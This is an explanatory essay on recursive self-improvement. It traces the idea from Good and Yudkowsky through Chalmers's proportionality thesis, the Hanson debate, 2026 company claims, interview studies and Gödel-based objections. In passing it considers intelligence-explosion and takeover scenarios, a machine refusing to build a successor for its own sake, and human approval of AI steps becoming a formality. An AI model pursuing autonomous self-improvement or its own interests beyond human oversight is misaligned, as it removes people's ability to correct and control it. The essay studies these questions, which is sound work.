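# Whether recursive self-improvement is a coherent idea and whether its gains compound

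## What the phrase means and the separate claims inside it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a more capable AI system, which then helps to produce the next. The definition leaves open how much of the work people still do, whether progress speeds up, and whether it reaches a limit. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a stronger idea, the intelligence explosion, in which the process would speed itself up until machines far surpassed people. For decades, mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists discussed these ideas. In 2026 AI companies began to describe RSI as near, and the phrase began to appear in the news.

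OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that RSI had not arrived and was not inevitable. Yet the two companies report that AI writes similar shares of their code, so their disagreement is at least partly about what the term means. Heusser (2026) accuses the companies of equivocation in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a polemical post on a software consultancy's blog. The post argues that the public hears that AI will make itself better and better, while the companies defend the smaller claim that a model can run the training of another model.

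### How a model is made, and what an improvement loop is

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, which are set by training. During training, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training then rewards good answers and completed tasks. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, and so do the many smaller experiments researchers use to choose data and methods for the next run. Developers test whether the resulting model is better largely by giving it tasks with checkable results. In SWE-bench, a standard programming test, the model receives a real bug report and the code it concerns, and its fix is checked against the project's own tests.

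Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* divides the work of developing AI into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). The successor this work produces is usually a newly trained model and only rarely a rewritten version of the old one.

An improvement loop is one full round of such work: propose a change, build it, evaluate it, keep or reject it, and start again from the result. The evaluator is whatever decides that one version beats another, such as a test suite, a stopwatch or a person. Anthropic runs a miniature loop each time it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed the code up as much as it can. Each new version also has to pass a fixed set of tests for correct results, so Claude rewrites the code, runs it,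 times it and tries again. This loop is not recursive, because the faster code trains a different, small model and Claude is no better at rewriting code at the end than it was at the start. Recursion would require the product of one round to take over the worker's job in the next.

### Where the term came from

The term "recursive self-improvement" grew out of "seed AI", a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was using by 1998. In September of that year, he announced a long, half-finished text to a mailing list in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), giving it several alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". When a new version came out in May 2000, he explained a seed AI as one that "can understand and rewrite its own source code", an explanation preserved in Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*.

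The exact phrase "recursive self-improvement" was in print by 15 June 2001. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a seed AI as "designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement". The entry refers to another of his 2001 texts, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, for the full definition, so that text may contain a slightly earlier use. Heusser suggests that the phrase may have first appeared around 2002, which is too late.

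The glossary distinguishes self-improvement from recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2002) explains why in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* by dividing any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material make the improver itself more intelligent. "Recursive" refers to a program getting better at making programs like itself, rather than only at a task such as chess.

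He did not treat the result as automatic. He wrote that a gain in the system's intelligence may let it improve some component a second time, but that the second improvement may not be enough to allow a third. He also warned against inferring a growth rate from the history of culture, because a seed AI would start with very weak intelligence and its progress might be slower than exponential early on and faster later.

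The same paper describes stages in how the AI and its programmers divide the work. At first the AI is no more useful than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Later it can improve a handful of its own components, but too few to speed up the project. In the next stage, the AI may have taken over a significant portion of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all of the overall progress. This stage is fairly close to what Anthropic reports of itself in 2026, where Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. Such development is still what Yudkowsky calls "programmer-dominated". A team of people and models makes the improvements, and only the models change much from one round to the next.

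The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2015. His paper, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, offered definitions and sorted self-improving software into types. When the companies took up the phrase a decade later, they did not share a single definition.

### What people mean by it in 2026

Anthropic defines RSI strictly, as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Its co-founder Jack Clark described it to journalists more plainly, as a system that anyone could tell to make a better version of itself and that would then do so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. The same article also applies the phrase to something much weaker, AI that helps to speed up AI research,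 though that use of the label may be the journalists' own. Anthropic said it already saw signs of this weaker kind. Four weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) returned to the strict meaning, quoting Clark on each version of Claude building the next "without human involvement".

The weaker meaning has defenders. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that a kind of RSI has been under way for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

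*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) deliberately defines recursive self-improvement broadly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, includes cases in which people do almost all the work and cases in which AI does all of it. He also includes systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build new ones, whether the gains explode or quickly fizzle out. But he requires each system in the chain to be better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research, a condition that looser uses of the phrase can omit.

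| Use | What counts as RSI | Who does the work | Happening in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A system designs and develops its own successor | The AI system, fully autonomously | No, by the company's own account |
| Ord | AI helps to make better AI, which can do the same in turn | Anything from mostly people to AI alone | Yes, in minor examples |
| Loose use (Thickstun, in Fortune) | AI helps people to build the next model | People, with AI in a supporting role | Yes, for years |

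The table partly settles Heusser's charge of equivocation. It is hard to accuse Anthropic of this, because it openly states the strict meaning and says that nobody has met it. OpenAI's "early signs" are more open to the charge, because they are not early under the loose meaning, and a reader would need to know which signs count under the strict one.

None of these uses requires the gains to compound. Anthropic's post distinguishes compounding from RSI in the three futures it describes. In one, the present trend stalls. In another, efficiency gains go on compounding while people still set research directions and judge results. AI systems become capable of what the post calls full RSI only in the third. So compounding might arrive before RSI in Anthropic's sense. RSI could also come first, since a system that built its successors unaided would satisfy the definition even if each was barely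 better than the one before.

Doing the work alone also doesn't guarantee a better product. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in the environment it had. He reports that the system did so from a single high-level prompt, and that when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a variety of them, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the one that made it, as expected given how much the scale of training matters and how little compute an ordinary user gets. The test shows that an AI system can carry out many of the steps by itself, but leaves open whether it would find the ideas that a better successor needs.

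Conitzer also saw the lack of a clear definition slow down people who knew the subject. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. Over two sessions the group filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from repairing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. The members quickly realised that they had to be clearer about what they meant by RSI. Does it count if people still perform some of the steps but the process as a whole goes much faster? Conitzer remarks that this already seems true today. Does it count if people only supply hardware or approve each proposed step, and the AI does everything else? In that case the approval might become a formality, given by people who no longer follow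 what is going on.

He came to think the deeper disagreement was about what would happen next. Some members might picture a process that fizzles out after producing somewhat better AI. Others might picture a much stronger version of today's digital systems, machines that run factories, or an intelligence whose reasoning people could not follow. Defining RSI will not settle which picture is right, because the pictures differ over how large the gains would be and where they would end.

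### Four claims

A person who says that recursive self-improvement is coming may therefore be asserting any or all of the following:

1. AI contributes to making its successor.
2. The successor is better at that same work, the making of AI.
3. The gains compound: what one round adds enlarges what the next round can add, as interest earns interest.
4. The process meets no limit before capabilities far beyond human ones.

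A carpenter's workbench shows how each claim can hold without the next. Suppose a carpenter builds a second bench on one whose top is 4 millimetres out of flat. If the new bench has deeper drawers but an equally uneven top, the old bench has contributed to the new one, but the new one may be no better for building benches. If the new top is flatter, the new bench is also a better place to build benches, but these gains can still fade. If the errors of successive benches run 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 millimetres, with each gain half the one before, the error will never fall below 2. The gains compound if each bench instead halves the error of the last, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5, so that precision doubles every time. Compounding can also stop, because wood swells in damp weather, and once the error is as small as the swelling, the next bench comes out no flatter.

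The carpenter stays at work throughout, but none of the four claims is about how much of the labour people do. That separate question matters a great deal for safety, and it may matter for speed, since AI works faster than people. But gains can compound while people still do some of the work, and they can still fade when the process is fully automatic.

The same gaps exist for AI. A model might write most of the code for a successor that is cheaper to run and more pleasant to talk to but no better at AI research. In Yudkowsky's example, where a second improvement fails to bring about a third, the AI does get better at improving AI, but the gains do not compound. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, also described how gains could reach a limit. He argued that a seed AI's path would depend on its intelligence, the efficiency of its code and the computing power available to it, and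 that an unlucky combination could keep it at the human level for years. He expected it to break through within ten years at most. This forecast was about computing power and efficiency, and does not follow from the idea of a machine improving itself.

Separating the claims also helps clarify the disagreements of 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes two doubters. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, thinks the process will take longer than Anthropic expects, a view compatible with accepting Anthropic's account of where it ends. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the company MechanizeWork, points to "data and compute bottlenecks", which are a reason to doubt that gains would compound, or keep compounding, no matter how much of the research AI took over.

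Whether the idea is coherent depends mainly on the claims that AI helps to make its successor and that the successor is better at the same work. No experiment can test these claims until someone specifies what counts as a contribution, in what sense a system improves itself if its successor is a separate model, and what "better" means when a new model gains in one respect and loses in another. The claims that gains compound and that no limit is near raise quantitative questions about how much each round yields and what eventually runs short. For these, clear definitions are only a starting point. The two groups of questions overlap somewhat, since saying that gains compound requires a scale on which to compare them.

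Some people think there is good reason to predict that the gains from recursive self-improvement will compound. Others think there is nothing definite to predict, because the idea of a system making itself "better" has no definite meaning. Still others find the idea clear enough and accept that AI already helps to build AI, but see no good reason yet to believe that the gains will compound for long.

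## The case that compounding is a well-founded prediction

The main argument that the gains will compound is about forty years older than the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur".

Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the version that people still quote. Written as numbered steps, it goes like this:

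1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine could in turn design one better than itself, many times over.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

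Good does not state step 4. He goes straight from a machine that could design better machines to an intelligence explosion. But his argument needs the step, because if the design process could not be repeated, there would be only one improved machine.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a reason to think that the gains could compound. A machine more intelligent than its human designers should also be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they could design. Since humans designed the first machine, the second is more intelligent than the first, and it can design a still more intelligent machine for the same reason.

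This reasoning implies that each machine is better than the one before, but not by how much. The improvements might keep getting smaller, as with the carpenter's benches, whose error kept shrinking but never fell below 2 millimetres. The series can end far above human ability only if the improvements don't shrink too fast.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers's full argument deals with the size of the steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one far beyond that, perhaps as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI (the equivalence premise), that AI will soon lead to AI+ (the extension premise), and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++ (the amplification premise). By "soon" he means within decades. All three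 hold only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to create other intelligent systems.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people make the first AI, because only some methods are easy to improve. Sexual reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a human brain in software has a similar drawback, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. With machine learning, by contrast, people can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Developers now make their models this way and constantly improve the method, so the premise looks stronger than it did in 2010. But it does not require recursion, because people could do all the extending themselves.

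The amplification premise is the recursive step in the argument. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Each generation multiplies intelligence by at least 1.1, so a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations.

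Suppose instead that the thesis fails in a way Chalmers describes, so that a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines go on improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% above the human starting point. The two cases begin with the same first machine and repeat the same process, and in both every machine is better than its designer. They differ only in whether the proportionality thesis holds, so the conclusion depends on it. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks this premise in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

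Chalmers weakens the thesis to make it easier to defend. It only has to hold for one type of machine over, say, a hundred generations, not for every possible system forever. He also shows that the argument can replace a single quantity called intelligence with a particular ability, such as programming, provided that better programs are better at writing programs. An explosion in programming ability would then matter outside programming only if it also improved other things, such as the ability to do science. Chalmers thinks it is more likely to improve science than happiness, though he notes that a better designer might also be better at designing happy systems.

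Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that fairly small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. An average person designs nothing of importance, while Alan Turing helped invent the computer. But this compares two people at one point in history, and the thesis is about a long line of designers, each of whom has to improve on the last one's work after the easier improvements have been made. Even if a slightly better designer achieves far more on the same problem, the problems could still get harder with every generation.

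Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, and claims only a "prima facie" case that some interesting abilities would explode. He also argues that computers get faster, and that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion even if returns diminished.

### What Chalmers allows to stop it

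The phrase "absent defeaters" rules out many cases. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war that destroys the technology. Others are motivational, and Chalmers considers these the most likely. People may not want to build machines more intelligent than themselves, or governments may prevent it. Such a machine may also decline to create a successor, because its designers made it that way or because it concludes that a successor would be bad for it. When Chalmers discussed government prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build the machines first.

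Chalmers also counts shortages of resources as defeaters, which matters for the doubts people raise in 2026. Matthew Barnett's "data and compute bottlenecks", for example, might stop the gains from compounding without refuting anything in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the line is blurry, because a machine without enough computers to build a better successor could be said either to have the capacity but lack the computers, or to lack the capacity. He says that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" for lack of resources such as energy, but that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of machines. That is an empirical estimate, and it does not follow from the argument from proportionality. Someone who accepts every premise still needs to know how many resources each generation requires before predicting whether the gains will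 compound.

### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turns the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. An AI does cognitive work that produces faster hardware, a larger system or better algorithms, and the improved system can then do more cognitive work. Yudkowsky calls the amount gained relative to the work put in the "return on cognitive reinvestment".

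Yudkowsky illustrates compounding with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago rackets court on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each one leads to is k. Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. While k stayed below 1, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. The counterpart of k for AI is the loop gain, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes by speeding up research. Yudkowsky says the reactor is an illustration and proves nothing about minds.

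The outcome depends on k, the size of each round of improvement relative to the one before. If k is well below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the result is what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence "fizzle". If k is slightly above 1, growth is steady and perhaps no faster than people can adapt to. If k is well above 1 and the rounds are quick, the result is an explosion. The length of a round matters as much as k. The reaction in Fermi's pile took minutes to double because some of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to prefer rewriting code to waiting for new chip factories. A gain of 0.1% every hour, reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, compared with 100-fold for an investment that pays that return once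 a year.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for compounding is the evolution of the human brain. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans.

He admits that species names are arbitrary markers, so he adds other evidence. The human brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. When a more efficient design evolved, the brain could have shrunk to save food without losing thinking power. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy. He also asks why no other species has nearly caught up with humans in intelligence, when many species are poisonous and none is far ahead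 of the rest. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, our ancestors should have slowed down and chimpanzees should have closed some of the distance.

Natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly once our ancestors competed mainly by being clever, and this could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably increased, but thinks it cannot hide very much. In a large population, a mutation that raises its bearer's reproductive success by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and in a population of 500,000 it takes about 875 generations to do so. A mutation one tenth as useful has one tenth the chance of spreading to everyone and takes ten times as long. If the benefit of each new mutation had dwindled, brain evolution would have slowed almost to a halt.

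He argues that natural selection applied roughly steady pressure to the brain from outside, and did not become more effective as the brain improved. An AI that improves itself would apply more pressure as it improved. If steady pressure produced steady gains, increasing pressure should produce accelerating gains. He therefore expects any particular system either to stall early without outside help or to start improving rapidly, with few outcomes in between.

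The evidence counts against a steep version of the fizzle, in which every modest gain in intelligence requires ten or a hundred times more effort than the one before. That pattern should have shown up between apes and people. The evidence is a weaker guide to what happens next. The record tracks reproductive success, and Yudkowsky concedes that rivalry for mates may have given a disproportionate advantage to people only slightly cleverer than their neighbours. Brains also seem to have stopped growing recently, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than we do. The limits childbirth places on head size may explain part of this, but he allows that the benefit of more thinking may also have levelled off.

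The main limitation is that the record stops at human beings, while the prediction concerns intelligence above the human level. Yudkowsky assumes that increasing intelligence will be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan. For example, they invented the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because half a wheel is useless to an animal. He also argues that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past the human level. That is fair, but the absence of a known reason is not a measurement, and he says himself that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

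### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought that such reasoning relied on too many new and untested ideas. Yudkowsky reports the debate from his own side, though he quotes Hanson at length. Hanson preferred to look at long-run growth. He counted perhaps four times when growth became much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, then humans, then farming, then industry. He estimated that the next such change would bring a doubling time of a week to a month.

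In this picture, progress comes from many inventions across an entire economy, whose members copy, sell and build on each other's work. No single AI would account for more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, just as no single person does now. AI would speed up the whole economy, without any one system improving itself past the rest. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary was fair.

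Yudkowsky replies that past growth trends cannot be relied on once brains begin to improve, because every improvement so far, from farming to computers, came from people whose brains stayed the same. He thinks the trends are fragile in the same way as the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that this trade-off shifted once central banks changed their policy, because people changed their behaviour too. Yudkowsky also complains that everyone who reasons from past trends picks a different one. Hanson picks economic revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil picks the growth of computing power, and an online commenter picked prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

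In Hanson's model, the workers were copies of human brains running on computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important changes. He argued that more minds help less than faster or larger ones, and that those help less than better-designed ones. In his view, no number of chimpanzees could do a person's intellectual work. In response to a draft of the paper, Hanson said that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible.

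On the point about a spread-out economy, Yudkowsky argues that the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead, even though knowledge makes more knowledge easier to get, because discoveries cross borders and lagging countries can easily adopt them. Our ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because the genes for better brains did not spread to the chimpanzees. So whether one AI project could leave the others behind depends partly on how easily its improvements spread to them. Chess programs had improved faster once their makers shared code, and this moved Yudkowsky significantly towards taking Hanson's scenario seriously, although he still expected a single project to pull ahead.

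The two men disagree less about whether gains compound than their quarrel suggests. The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years, and Hanson expected it to double far faster. They disagreed about who would produce the compounding growth and what would drive it. The growth Hanson expected comes largely from copying workers, and a copy is no better at AI research than the original. That growth could therefore happen without recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, which requires each system to be better than the last at intellectual work.

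### How high the limit would be

Most defenders of the intelligence explosion agree with the common complaint that nothing grows forever. Yudkowsky writes that an AI's changes to its own code will eventually "hit a ceiling". Chalmers accepts that physics imposes limits, and in his 2012 reply to commentators he defines a singularity as a rapid rise to intelligence far above human levels, without mentioning infinity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise define the explosion by its result, systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, where many defenders of the idea write, describes the process as repeating only "until some limit".

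Chalmers and Yudkowsky argue that the limit of intelligence lies far above human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest possible intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that human brains are poorly suited to much of what we now use them for. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and Garry Kasparov played chess with brain systems that had evolved for other purposes. Chess programs later became far stronger than he was.

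These are good reasons to think that there is room for ability above the human level, but improvement can stall long before it uses that room. In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, the process stalls about 21% above its starting point, and it would do so even if physics allowed minds a million times better. A limit can come from the task or from the process of improvement, and the arithmetic and chess examples concern only the task.

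### Who holds the view

Public forecasts do not reliably show how many people expect compounding, because they are often about something else. Jack Clark's forecast for 2028, for example, was about who would train a successor and did not cover how much better the successor would be.

Interviews allow finer distinctions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report 25 interviews from August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. About one in seven of the 182 people they invited agreed to take part. They found people through papers on the subject, conference workshops, contacts and recommendations, including recommendations of people who might disagree. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other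 five came from industry and nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself and needs no people.

Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could achieve recursive self-improvement, though according to another passage in the paper, all but one acknowledged the possibility. The discrepancy may come from how the answers were sorted. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people cited limits on compute and five cited limits on data. One of those five, who works at a leading company, said that self-improvement can go only as far as data allows.

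Many in this group accepted that AI could improve AI, and many doubted that the result would be explosive. The 16 who voiced doubts may still include people who thought an explosion likely on balance. The results also can't be generalized to all AI researchers, since people with strong views may have been more likely to accept an invitation, and ten participants were recruited through personal networks. Only one author identified the recurring themes in the transcripts, and the AI system Claude classified each participant's position on some questions, including how clear the path to automated AI research looked. The interviews took place before the companies' 2026 announcements.

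The sharpest division was between companies and universities. Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at these companies, and some participants pointed out that the companies need to impress investors. Being close to the work might make researchers better informed or just more inclined to believe in rapid progress, and it isn't possible to tell which from 25 interviews.

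Some answers are relevant to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, which would help one project pull ahead. Others doubted that the advantage could stay secret for long, since employees change jobs, rivals spy, and different groups often make the same discovery.

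Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce many ideas. A researcher at a large technology company said they might come to see an intelligence explosion as closer if models got better at judging research ideas, including ideas in areas whose papers they had not trained on.

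## The case that the idea is incoherent

Some critics think "recursive self-improvement" does not describe anything that could happen. If they are right, there are no gains to compound, and evidence about growth is irrelevant. Their charge is hard to establish, because an idea is incoherent only when nothing could count as an instance of it, as with a married bachelor. An idea whose instances are rare or very hard to build is still coherent.

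### Seeing oneself from outside

*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post by the writer William Benzon, consists mostly of a dialogue with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In his preface, Benzon complains that "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) sounds technical but has no technical definition. In the dialogue, he asks how an AI would figure out what code to write. He wonders whether believers in RSI imagine an AI that sees its own code from the outside, as a programmer does, and what that could mean for a language model.

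Claude argued that a system cannot take an outside view of itself, in answer to a question from Benzon. It wrote that a system cannot be both the object of an analysis and the framework for it "without remainder", that Gödel proved this about arithmetic and Turing about computation, and that people would have to keep supplying the outside view. Benzon did not mention Gödel or Turing in his question, but he published the answer under a title that endorses its conclusion.

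The complaint about definitions is weak because at least Anthropic's strict definition is clear enough to apply. The argument from Gödel needs closer examination.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules of inference exact enough for a machine to apply. He showed that if a formal system can express basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in it. He coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be about proofs, and then constructed one that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved this statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, which would be a contradiction. A consistent system therefore has no proof of the statement, so the statement is true. In 1936 Turing proved a similar result, that no program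 can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input.

Neither result stops a program from finding a better program. Suppose a program sorts lists by insertion, taking each item in turn and sliding it back to its proper place. For a million items in random order, this takes about 250 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two, needs about 20 million. A short proof establishes the difference, and timing the two methods confirms it. If the program replaced its own sorting routine with merge sort, it would have improved itself, even if it still could not prove some truths of arithmetic.

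A better version of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, derive from it that no general procedure can decide, for every possible modified program, whether it meets a given standard of performance. So a self-improving program cannot have a perfect judge of its own changes. But it can get by with an imperfect judge, which approves some good changes and turns down everything it is unsure about. Nor does the theorem favour an outside observer. It rules out a general procedure for judging programs no matter who applies it, so an engineer who examines the AI from outside has no such procedure either. Engineers manage by testing, and a program can test too. (Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about the soundness of a successor's reasoning, but testing a successor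 requires no such proof.)

Gödel's own proof tells against the claim that a system cannot take itself as its object, because the proof works only if arithmetic can describe proofs in arithmetic. Programs can do something similar with their own text. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved his second recursion theorem: for any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly as its own transformed version does. It follows that whatever one can compute from the text of a program, some program can compute from its own text. The simplest case is a program that prints itself. An English sentence can do much the same:

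Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole sentence again, using its words once as the instruction and once as the material it works on. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a fixed number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of its own code. The number of steps is fixed because an unlimited simulation might never finish. The construction shows that a program can inspect and change itself, but not that the change will be an improvement.

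Compilers routinely do something like this. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a processor can run, and many compilers can translate their own source code. Suppose programmers add a method for producing faster code to a compiler's source. The old compiler translates the new source into a compiler that uses the new method but still runs at the old speed. That compiler then translates the same source again, and the result both produces fast code and runs fast. A third pass changes nothing, because the same method applied to the same source gives the same output. The compiler has improved itself without paradox, but only once and with a method that people supplied.

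Claude's point about weights, the numbers that training sets, is the part of the objection that survives. Code contains names, steps and signs of what its programmer intended, whereas a model's weights are hundreds of billions of numbers whose structure researchers have only begun to work out. Zhang and colleagues add that the weights are far too numerous to fit into the text a model can take in at once, and they find no established evidence that models in use can read or control their own weights. Research on whether models have any inside knowledge of themselves is divided. In work that Zhang and colleagues review, Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such privileged access.

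A model cannot currently improve itself by understanding its weights and correcting them, but the engineers who build models cannot read the weights either. They change the training code, data and methods, which they can read, and then train a new model. An AI can work on the same materials, and Claude already does a small part of this when it speeds up training code. The dialogue in Benzon's post makes a similar point about people, who became better thinkers by inventing writing, arithmetic and computers, without inspecting their neurons. Claude also granted there that evolutionary search over designs is recursive self-improvement in a "limited and well-defined sense", so the idea has at least one well-defined instance and is not incoherent.

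### Which self improves

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is. Making a new AI model takes people, test suites and data centres as well as the existing model, and it is unclear from the phrase which of these are part of the "self" that improves.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company fixes a test that rejects correct code, and the next model, trained with the fixed test, is better at AI research. It is unclear whether anything in this example has improved itself.

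If the self is a single program, nothing has improved itself, because the old model is unchanged and a person made the new one better. On this reading, recursive self-improvement requires a program to change its own code or weights in a way that makes it better at making such changes. Even then, the boundary of the self is uncertain, because an AI agent consists of a model and the ordinary code that gives it tools and memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Gödel Agent, which Yin and colleagues presented in 2025, rewrites this surrounding code but doesn't change the model. Whether it changes all of itself or only a part depends on whether the model counts as part of the agent.

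If the self is a line of successors, "self" means something closer to "family". Each member helps to make the next, and the line improves even though no member improves itself. In the example, the old model's share of the work counts as self-improvement, but the engineer's repair is still outside help. Good and Chalmers both reason about a series of this kind. Chalmers's suggestion that a machine might refuse to build a successor because the successor would be bad for it makes sense only if the two are different machines. This reading also greatly weakens Benzon's objection, since a model that tests its successor is looking at another system from outside, as a programmer does.

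If the self is the whole organisation, then the engineer, the test, both models and the data centre all belong to it, and her repair is a clear case of self-improvement. RSI in this sense is old, since chip makers have long used computers to design the chips for faster computers. Hanson's picture of AI progress extends the self further, to the entire economy. It is hard to doubt that such a self exists and improves. The open question is whether AI makes each round of improvement larger or quicker.

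Each of these readings is coherent, so the ambiguity doesn't make the phrase empty, but it does make it easy to mistake evidence for one reading as evidence for another. Anthropic's report that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code describes a change inside an organisation where people still choose the goals and judge the results. A prediction that AI will go on improving without people describes a line of successors that no longer needs the organisation. Getting from the report to the prediction requires an argument that the models could take over everything those people do.

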